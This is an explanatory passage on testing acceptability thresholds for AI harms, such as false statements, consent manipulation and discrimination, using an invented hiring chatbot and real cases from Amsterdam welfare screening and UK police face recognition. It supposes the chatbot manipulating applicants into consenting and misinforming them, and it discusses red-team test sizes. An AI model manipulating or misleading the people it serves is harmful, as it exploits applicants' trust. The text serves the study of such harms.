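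Using the upper bound also fails more good tools. A tool with a true rate of 0.5%, half of what the threshold allows, would show more than 4 falsehoods and fail 56% of the time. In a test of 5,000 interviews, the limit would be 38 falsehoods, and the same tool would pass 99% of the time. A provider that tests less is therefore more likely to see a good tool fail, which seems fair, since the provider decides how much to test.

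The sample needed to show that a rate is below a threshold grows steeply as the rate approaches the threshold, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out for systems that learn by trial and error. If checkers find falsehoods in 0.3% of interviews, about 700 interviews are enough to show that the true rate is below 1%, but if they find them in 0.8%, about 7,000 are needed.

The provider also has to state which bound it uses. The 0.77% is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the top. A standard 95% interval splits that chance between its two ends, so its upper end is higher, at 0.87%. With 4 falsehoods instead of 3, the tool would pass on the one-sided bound, at 0.91%, but fail on the upper end of the interval, at 1.02%.

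### When testers find nothing

If a proportion p of interviews contain falsehoods, the chance that checkers find none in n interviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A clean test of 300 interviews supports a rate below 1%, and a clean test of 1,000 supports a rate below 0.3%, but no number of clean interviews supports a rate of zero.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the 3/n rule when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects not seen in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The result can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not the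 most likely one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. One widely used set has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on the model's harm rate is 0.57%. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get this result 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would get it 77% of the time, so the result barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

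Testing alone is impractical for showing that a failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion. The provider of the invented tool would need 300,000 clean test interviews to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 interviews reveal a pregnancy. Restricting the recruiter's summary to fixed fields would take less work and be more convincing.

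### An undecided result

The provider tests the chatbot's consent request on 1,000 applicants. Of the 500 who read the plain notice, 34% agree to the reuse of their data, compared with 37% of the 500 whom the chatbot asks. The rise of 3 percentage points is below the 5 that the threshold allows, but its 95% interval is wide:

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63/500 + 0.34 × 0.66/500) ≈ 0.03 ± 0.06

The true effect could be anywhere from about −3 to +9 points. The chatbot may lower consent or raise it by nearly twice the permitted amount, so the test does not show whether the chatbot meets the threshold. A trial this small was unlikely to show that, because the provider needed well over 1,000 people per group even if the chatbot had no effect.

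With about 4,400 people per group, the interval would narrow to plus or minus 2 points. If the trial again showed a rise of 3 points, the interval would run from 1 to 5 and the tool would just pass. But if the true rise is 3 points, about half of such trials would show a larger rise, and the tool would fail in those trials. For an 80% chance of passing, the provider would need about 9,000 people per group.

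As with the disparity threshold, an undecided result should not count as a pass, but it need not count as a final failure. In 2008, after a study linked a diabetes drug to heart attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule with a middle zone for new diabetes drugs. The company had to estimate how many times as likely patients on the drug were to have a heart attack or similar event as patients not on it, with a 95% interval. The upper end of the interval had to be below 1.8 for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but would very likely have to run a large trial afterwards to show that it was below 1.3.

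The trials found no increased risk (Mezher 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*), and the FDA then proposed a broader safety review. Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* reports that the agency withdrew the 2008 rule. The episode shows how a regulator can act on an undecided result and how much it can cost to settle one.

A provider can also defeat a threshold by repeating a test until the tool passes. A tool with a true falsehood rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of producing 299 clean interviews. If the provider tried five fresh samples and reported only the best, that chance would rise to 23%. A provider that wants up to five attempts should say so beforehand and require 99% confidence from each, which takes 459 clean interviews. Alternatively, it could use an interval that stays valid however often someone looks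 at the data, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* does. Such intervals are wider, so this option also requires more tests.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

An upper bound accounts only for sampling error, so it will be too low if, for example, the checkers miss some falsehoods. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug trial reports none. If the provider's checkers catch only 80% of falsehoods, the upper bound of 0.77% becomes 0.77 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.97%, and the tool barely passes. If they catch 70%, it becomes 1.1% and the tool fails. The provider can estimate the catch rate by slipping known falsehoods into the transcripts.

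The 1,000 interviews may also be less varied than 1,000 independent ones would be. Suppose 50 come from each of 20 employers. If one employer's pay records are out of date, the tool may misinform all 50 of its applicants, while a sample without that employer would show none of these errors. For errors of this kind, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 1,000, so the provider should include many more employers and test fewer interviews from each.

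A fixed set of test questions has a similar limitation, because applicants will ask questions that no tester thought of. The provider therefore needs to know the model's accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US standards institute, now separates this figure from a model's accuracy on a fixed set.

Safety engineers cover such gaps with a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. The provider could add a margin to the 1% threshold by requiring an upper bound of 0.8% or less. The result of 0.77% would still pass, but it would leave little room for anything the checkers miss.

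### Four ways to combine results

To see how a decision rule works, it helps to set uncertainty aside. Suppose the provider knows the true results for two versions of the tool:

| | False statements (at most 1%) | Rise in consent (at most 5 points) | Impact ratio for women (at least 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version J | 0.2% | 9 points | 0.95 |
| Version K | 0.9% | 4 points | 0.81 |

A weighted sum turns each result into a score and adds the scores. The provider could divide each harm by the amount its threshold allows, which gives version J scores of 0.2, 1.8 and 0.25. For the impact ratio, the harm is the shortfall from 1, and the threshold allows 0.20. With equal weights, J averages 0.75 and K averages 0.88. If an average below 1 is acceptable, both versions pass and J is the better one, even though its chatbot steers people almost twice as much as the threshold allows.

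This is a compensatory rule, because a good result on one harm can make up for a failure on another. It has the advantage of rewarding a provider for further reducing a harm that already meets its threshold. But the weights set exchange rates between harms: in this example, one percentage point of false statements counts the same as five points of extra consent, so the provider has adopted a common unit without defending it.

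Requiring the tool to meet every threshold is a non-compensatory rule. Under this rule, J fails and K passes, and nobody has to decide how many false statements are as bad as a biased ranking. But the rule treats a rise in consent of 5.1 points the same as a rise of 50, and it gives the provider no reason to improve K, which only just passes on every harm.

Requiring a tool to pass every test also rejects more good tools as the number of tests grows. If a good tool has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. Adding tests does not make it easier for a bad tool to pass, because it must still pass the test for the threshold it breaks.

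A strict order of priority also avoids weights. Suppose the provider puts discrimination first, false statements second and consent third. It picks the version with the best impact ratio, and looks at the next harm only if two versions tie. J beats K, but a version with a ratio of 0.951 and false statements in a third of its interviews would beat J. Measured ratios almost never tie exactly, so in practice the provider would ignore every harm but the first. The order is more useful for deciding which failure engineers should fix first.

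The fourth approach, outranking, works more like a vote with vetoes. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, describes one such method, ELECTRE TRI, which sorts options into ordered categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". For version J, it works roughly like this:

1. The provider gives each harm a weight, say 0.40 for discrimination, 0.35 for false statements and 0.25 for consent.
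2. It adds the weights of the harms on which J is at least as good as the threshold. J does well enough on the first two, so its total is 0.75.
3. It checks for vetoes. If the veto margin for consent is 3 points, a rise of 8 points or more rules out a version whatever its other results. J's rise is 9 points, so the provider rejects it.
4. If there is no veto, it accepts any version whose total reaches a level fixed in advance, say 0.70.

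A version that matched J but raised consent by 6.5 points would pass, because the miss is too small for a veto. Larger misses reduce the total gradually. If only misses above 1 point count towards a veto, a rise of 7.7 points would cut the total from 0.75 to 0.45, and the version would fail.

The weights in ELECTRE TRI set how strongly each harm counts in the vote, not how much of one harm can be traded for another. Once J meets the threshold for discrimination, its ratio of 0.95 counts no more than 0.81 would. The method can therefore tolerate a small miss without letting an excellent result on one harm offset a terrible result on another.

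The drawback of this method is that it requires choosing many numbers. Ersek Uyanık counts 3n + np + 1 for n harms and p categories, which is 16 for this example and 31 with six harms. People tend to give arbitrary answers when asked for these numbers directly, so it is more reliable to ask whether they would accept a tool that meets one set of thresholds and misses the others. But even with four harms and no vetoes, there are 168 possible patterns of answers. Requiring the tool to meet every threshold is the only one of these patterns that never allows a miss.

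Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires each residual risk to be acceptable, as well as the overall residual risk. A provider that has declared a rise above 5 points unacceptable therefore can't use a weighted sum or an outranking total to accept a rise of 6.5. It should first reject every version that fails any threshold. It can then use one of the other rules to choose among the remaining versions, where a poor choice does less damage.

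### How AI assessment frameworks combine risks

Existing frameworks offer little help with this step. Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes. Most tell assessors to reach an overall judgment but do not explain how. Those with exact rules use one of three:

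- The overall risk is the highest rating on any dimension.
- The overall score is the average of the scores on each dimension.
- The assessor adds some sets of scores and subtracts others.

Taking the highest rating is non-compensatory, since a tool with one severe risk is rated severe however well it does elsewhere. Averaging is compensatory, so low risks can offset a severe one. The scores being averaged are also usually numbers assigned to words such as "moderate", which brings back the problem with doing arithmetic on risk levels.

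None of the exact rules adjusts its weights to how the system is used. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that experts in each field agree on how much each dimension matters there, so that all hiring tools would be judged by one set of weights and medical tools by another. This would stop providers from choosing weights that favor their own products, but the experts would still have to decide how much bias an improvement in transparency can excuse. NIST says in its ARIA pilot evaluation report that it still intends to explore the weighting of indicators.

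Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most capable models decide whether to accept each risk separately, and that their safety frameworks include little or nothing about the total risk. They list as an open problem whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, one unacceptable risk already makes a high-risk system unacceptable.

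### When several tolerable harms fall on the same people

The overall residual risk can be unacceptable even if the tool meets every threshold. Suppose three harms each affect 2% of 10,000 applicants, and 2% is acceptable for each. The harms could fall on 600 different applicants, or all three could fall on the same 200. Testing each harm separately gives the same results in both cases.

Such overlap is quite likely in hiring. An applicant returning to work after an illness may rank lower because of the gap in her CV. She may also ask about unusual hours, which the employer's records don't cover, and so get more made-up answers. Because she badly needs the job, she may agree to anything the chatbot asks.

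The provider can check whether the harms fall on the same people without needing a common unit. If the three harms were unrelated, about 12 of the 10,000 applicants would suffer two or more of them by chance. If the test finds 150 such applicants, the harms are concentrated in a particular group, and the provider should find out who they are. It could set a threshold in advance, for example at 25 applicants. This method counts a false statement and a wrongful rejection as one harm each, so the provider can use it to detect a cluster but not to measure how severe the harm is.

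Testers should look for every harm in the same interviews. Suppose they test for three harms separately, using 1,000 interviews for each, and find none. Each test gives an upper bound of 0.3%, and adding the bounds gives 0.9% for the chance of suffering any of the harms. If they check one set of 1,000 interviews for all three and find none, the bound on that chance is 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious bounds makes the result more pessimistic than anyone intended.

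Harm also accumulates across employers. If ten employers use the same tool, it may wrongly exclude an applicant from all ten for the same reason, whereas ten different recruiters would probably make different mistakes. Raman and colleagues expect the most likely insidious harms from AI to come from the cumulative effect of many systems in important areas of life. The provider can at least run each CV through the tool for several employers' vacancies and count how many qualified applicants it rejects every time.

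### Whether benefits may count

EU law lets a manufacturer sell a medical device whose benefits outweigh its risks, but the AI Act has no equivalent clause for high-risk systems. Some legal scholars would let a provider consider the cost of a safeguard, but even they deny that a system's usefulness can offset the harm it does.

The best argument for counting benefits is that rejecting a tool can also hurt people. If human recruiters mislead applicants in 3% of interviews, withholding a tool that does so in 1.2% leaves applicants worse off. Risk managers have a principle for such cases called "globally at least equivalent", which Ziosi and colleagues explain allows someone to accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The principle works well when both risks are of the same kind, such as false statements by people and by software. It is little help if the tool makes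 fewer false statements than recruiters but discriminates more, because weighing the reduction in false statements against the increase in discrimination requires a common unit.

Even in the easy case, the provider should use the comparison when it sets the threshold. It could have first measured how often recruiters state falsehoods, found a rate of 3%, and chosen a threshold of 1.5%. If it measures the recruiters' rate only after its tool has failed with 1.2%, nobody can tell whether it would have done so had the tool passed.

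Whether a benefit can justify a looser threshold also depends on who receives it. Faster answers help the same applicants who may get a false one, so a jury of applicants could reasonably accept a looser threshold for them. Savings for employers don't give applicants that reason, because they do nothing for a woman whom the tool wrongly rejects. If two versions meet every threshold, the provider can use either kind of benefit to choose between them, since there is no failure to excuse.

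### The decision on the invented tool

The provider now has results for the version it wants to sell. It treats a numerical threshold as met only if the relevant end of the interval is on the acceptable side.

| Harm | Kind of threshold | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by sex | Number: impact ratio above 0.80 | 0.83, interval 0.72 to 0.96 | Undecided, so no release without more data |
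| Privacy intrusion: inferring emotions or pregnancy | Absolute limit on the tool's functions | Inspector finds no forbidden function | Met, with a new inspection for each version |
| Privacy intrusion: illness inferred from CV gaps | Rating: serious harm must be "remote" | 2 of 100 CVs fall below the cutoff, rated "remote" | Met, with the reasons on file |
| Privacy intrusion: published transcripts | Number: re-identification risk of at most 0.09 | 0.083 | Met, but no publication until someone removes identifying remarks |
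| Manipulation: consent to data reuse | Number: rise of at most 5 points | 3 points, interval −3 to +9 | Undecided, so the chatbot may not ask for consent |
| Epistemic harm: false statements | Number: at most 1% of interviews | 0.3%, upper bound 0.77% | Met, with corrections sent to the people misled |

Suppose the sales team proposes a weighted sum. The tool earns 1 point for each threshold it meets, half a point for each undecided one and nothing for each one it breaks. Discrimination counts double, and the tool needs 70% of the 7 available points to be released. It earns 1 for discrimination, 0.5 for consent and 4 for the rest, which is 5.5 out of 7, or 79%. The weighted sum would therefore allow the release, but a rule that the tool must meet every threshold would not, because the results for discrimination and consent are undecided.

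The second rule is the right one here because, under the weighted sum, failing the manipulation threshold could never stop a release by itself. Even if the chatbot raised consent by 40 points, the tool would still score 5 out of 7, or 71%, and go on sale.

So the provider does not release this version, but it has different remedies for the two undecided results. It can resolve the consent result immediately by replacing the chatbot's request with the plain written notice. Fewer applicants may agree to the reuse of their data, but the provider no longer has any chatbot pressure to measure.

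Testing for discrimination will take longer. If the ratio stays at 0.83, the provider will need data on about 12,300 applicants of each sex to show that the tool meets the 0.80 threshold. It can run the tool on old applications, or in the background while recruiters decide without seeing its ranking, and look for overlapping harms at the same time. A fairer version of the tool could meet the threshold with the applicants the provider already has. If it shortlisted 285 of the 1,000 women instead of 250, the ratio would be 0.95, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.09.

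## How thresholds failed or were moved in two public systems

The provider of the invented tool kept to its thresholds when they blocked a release, but real organisations are under more pressure to give way. Amsterdam built a model to find welfare applications worth investigating, tried to make it treat groups equally, and dropped it when a live pilot showed that it still treated them unequally. British police chiefs made a face recognition system stricter to reduce bias, then reversed the change a month later because officers were getting fewer leads.

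### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's staff check new welfare applications for mistakes and pass worrying ones to an investigator, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Smart Check, a statistical model trained on past investigations, was meant to take over the first check. The city wanted it to send fewer people for investigation, be right about more of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than caseworkers. The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm had played a leading role when Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

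The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. None of the 15 was sex, ethnic background or another protected characteristic, but the designers knew that some could act as stand-ins for one. The city therefore compared the model's errors across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model, where "blameless" means that an application did not warrant investigation:

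| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants who were blameless but flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the second measure because an investigation can distress someone who has done nothing wrong, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the fourth measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. Rejecting it made the city's task harder, because the model appeared to favour non-Dutch applicants on that measure.

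The second measure still understates the problem. It puts the figure for non-Dutch applicants 29% higher than for Dutch applicants, while the third measure puts it 70% higher. The two differ because staff had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch, which left fewer blameless non-Dutch applicants for the model to flag. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, their mistakes would have made the model look fairer on the city's chosen measure.

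Setting a threshold requires choosing a limit as well as a measure. The city aimed for equal shares, but exact equality almost never happens, and Lighthouse Reports mentions no maximum gap that would have stopped a release.

### A correction that did not last

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. But the caseworkers also wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants somewhat more often than non-Dutch ones.

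To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that investigations had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants. In the non-Western group, each problem case would count as 0.83 of a case and each blameless one as 1.25. In the Western group, these weights would be swapped. Problem cases would then make up half the weighted total in each group, so the model would be less likely to learn to treat signs of a foreign background as signs of a bad application.

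In the next test, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. From June to August 2023, the city let the corrected model check all incoming applications, with real consequences. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the pilot as neither fair nor effective. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

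The model produced too many investigations because staff had labelled more than half of its training cases as worth investigating, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have fixed this by raising the 0.56 cutoff. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and no similar adjustment was available. Lighthouse Reports gives no confidence intervals for the gaps, so chance may account for some of the reversal, but with these results the city could hardly claim that the model treated groups equally.

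Of the city's aims, fairness was therefore probably the main reason the project stopped. A city that cared only about efficiency could have raised the cutoff and tried again. It helped that the city had promised something it could check, and that it recalculated the same measure once real applicants were involved.

### An objection about the purpose of the tool

Amsterdam's participation council, which speaks for people on benefits, opposed Smart Check before the pilot. Its members did not want the city to use software to pick out suspects among people who had come to it for help. Narrowing the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants did not address this objection, because even a model with no gap would have treated every applicant as a possible cheat.

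The city had reasons for going ahead. Not everyone who applies for welfare is entitled to it, so someone has to check applications, and the caseworkers who did it were biased too. If the model had worked as planned, fewer people would have faced an investigation. The city was also unusually open, giving journalists its code and running tests for them on data it could not legally share. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide.

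These are good reasons to prefer a fair model to an unfair one, but they assume that the city should rank applicants by suspicion at all. The council objected that this question should be decided before anyone chose a fairness measure. The city never accepted the objection, and the project ended for other reasons. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have kept using Smart Check despite opposition from the same people.

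### Face recognition in the UK police database

British police can search the Police National Database with a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, and get back arrest photographs of people who look similar. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 19 million photographs and around 25,000 searches a month. The match setting is the similarity score at which the system reports a match. Raising it produces fewer wrong faces but misses more of the right ones.

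The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test facial recognition. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 custody photographs divided evenly by sex and between three ethnic groups. Testers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph was not. In the latter, any match the system reports is false.

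| Match setting | True matches found | False matches: white people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman. At 0.70, the rates were 71.6% and 14.9%. Lowering the setting reduced the ratio between the two rates from about 100 to about 5, but increased the difference from 10 percentage points to 57. An acceptability threshold based on the ratio alone would therefore favour 0.70, even though it produces far more false matches for both groups.

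The people whose old custody photographs come up in a search are more at risk than the person in the CCTV picture. They are usually of the same sex and ethnic group as that person, so a false match for a Black woman will tend to put another Black woman on the list of possible suspects.

At 0.85 the laboratory judged the differences in false matches too small to be statistically significant. Under one of its criteria, a system is equitable if differences between groups are not significant. But only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so 1.2% represents roughly seven searches. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but a disparity appeared in the searches that should have succeeded. The system found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. A missed match may spare a guilty person, but it can also leave a victim's case unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

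### The higher match setting lasts a month

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed what happened next from internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher match setting. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to the documents, the higher setting had significantly reduced the impact of bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

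At 25,000 searches a month, that means the number with a possible match fell from 14,000 to 3,500. A possible match can be the wrong person, so the drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest setting kept 92% of true matches. If police pictures were as clear as the volunteers', most of the lost leads would have been false. But CCTV stills are often blurred, and a blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so the forces may have lost many real suspects too. To find out, someone would have to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many identified the right person.

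Raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 in the test reduced the share of true matches found by only 1.6 points, while the overall rate of false matches fell from 2.7% to 0.2%, so a compromise may have been available. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which setting the police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the system finds over 99% of true matches at the operational setting. The test reached that level only at about 0.80 or below, where the disparities in false matches are large, so the police may be using a setting in that range.

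The police's best defence is that a match does not decide anything by itself, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer check each result, and both are supposed to seek other evidence before acting. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The Home Office also stresses the harm that losing a lead can do, since the searches help to catch rapists and other dangerous criminals. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The police stood to lose more than convenience, but he is right that they kept the benefit of the looser setting while other people bore the extra risk.

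The police could also use the laboratory's report to argue that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm. With the setting at 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to follow the pattern of arrests, their share fell to 9%, and white men's share rose from 4% to 29%. Black women were still heavily overrepresented, since they account for about 1% of the arrests in the calculation, compared with 69% for white men. The real database has a different mix of people and is about a hundred times larger, so these shares will not apply to it exactly.

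### What the government, police and regulators did next

Regulators and the public heard about the bias late. A Home Office minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that the laboratory had shared its first findings in March 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The ICO learned of it only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the first findings, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the meantime, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, had urged forces to "fully exploit" such searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported.

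When the Home Office published the test in December 2025, it said that the police had reissued their guidance and that it had bought a new algorithm that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". That wording doesn't rule out other settings, so forces could again ask for a looser one if the fair one gives them too few leads.

The Home Office also asked HMICFRS to check whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026, and their findings weaken the police's main defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes them as saying that some investigators did not know that results were intelligence, not evidence. Some officers acted on possible matches without enough further checks. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate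 action. Inspectors also found that users had searched with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The looser match setting depends on human checks that do not always work.

Searching has continued on the same scale. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, says the inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the setting went up in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same searches.

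The government plans a law with specific powers and duties for the police and an independent body that can enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). The ICO has audited several forces and found inconsistent compliance and weaknesses in senior oversight and record-keeping (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). On 25 November 2026 a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology and mentioned concerns about bias in face recognition (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026). An enforcement body would be most useful here if any change to the match setting needed its approval.

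### Signs that a threshold has been gamed or relaxed

Comparing the date a threshold was set with the date of the first test report often shows a reviewer whether someone chose the threshold after seeing the results. In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures and better on the fourth, so a less scrupulous city could have seen the results and then defined fairness by the fourth measure. If the decision has no date, the reviewer should ask for earlier drafts and for the results on the measures the organisation rejected.

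A system that passes in testing but fails in use is easy to miss unless reviewers ask for the same measure, calculated for the same groups on live cases. Amsterdam had this figure, and it showed the reversal within three months. Before live use, a reviewer can compare how common the problem is in the training data and in ordinary cases. A gap like the one between more than half and 7% is a warning that test results may not hold. For face recognition, the equivalent warning is a difference in picture quality, since the laboratory used clear photographs and the police often don't.

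Relaxing a threshold is sometimes justified. The police chiefs might have had a good case if new evidence had shown that the bias was smaller than they had thought, or that officers caught nearly every false match. In their documents, however, they gave lost leads as the reason and accepted that the higher setting had reduced the bias. A reviewer should ask for the log of changes to the setting and the minutes that explain them. If the harm is unchanged and only the drawbacks of preventing it have become clearer, the organisation has relaxed its threshold because it was inconvenient.

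An organisation can easily miss a harm that grows while it is reducing another. Smart Check already flagged blameless full-time parents more often than other blameless applicants, and correcting for nationality widened the gap. The city had the data but was not trying to correct the bias against parents. A table of error rates for every group, before and after each correction, would show the problem.

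The missing police figure is the number of people whom officers questioned because of a false match and then cleared, broken down by ethnicity and sex. It would show how much harm the looser setting does, which neither the laboratory's test nor the count of wrongful arrests can show. To produce it, forces would have to record every search and its outcome, but CaraComp reports that the inspectors found gaps in those records.
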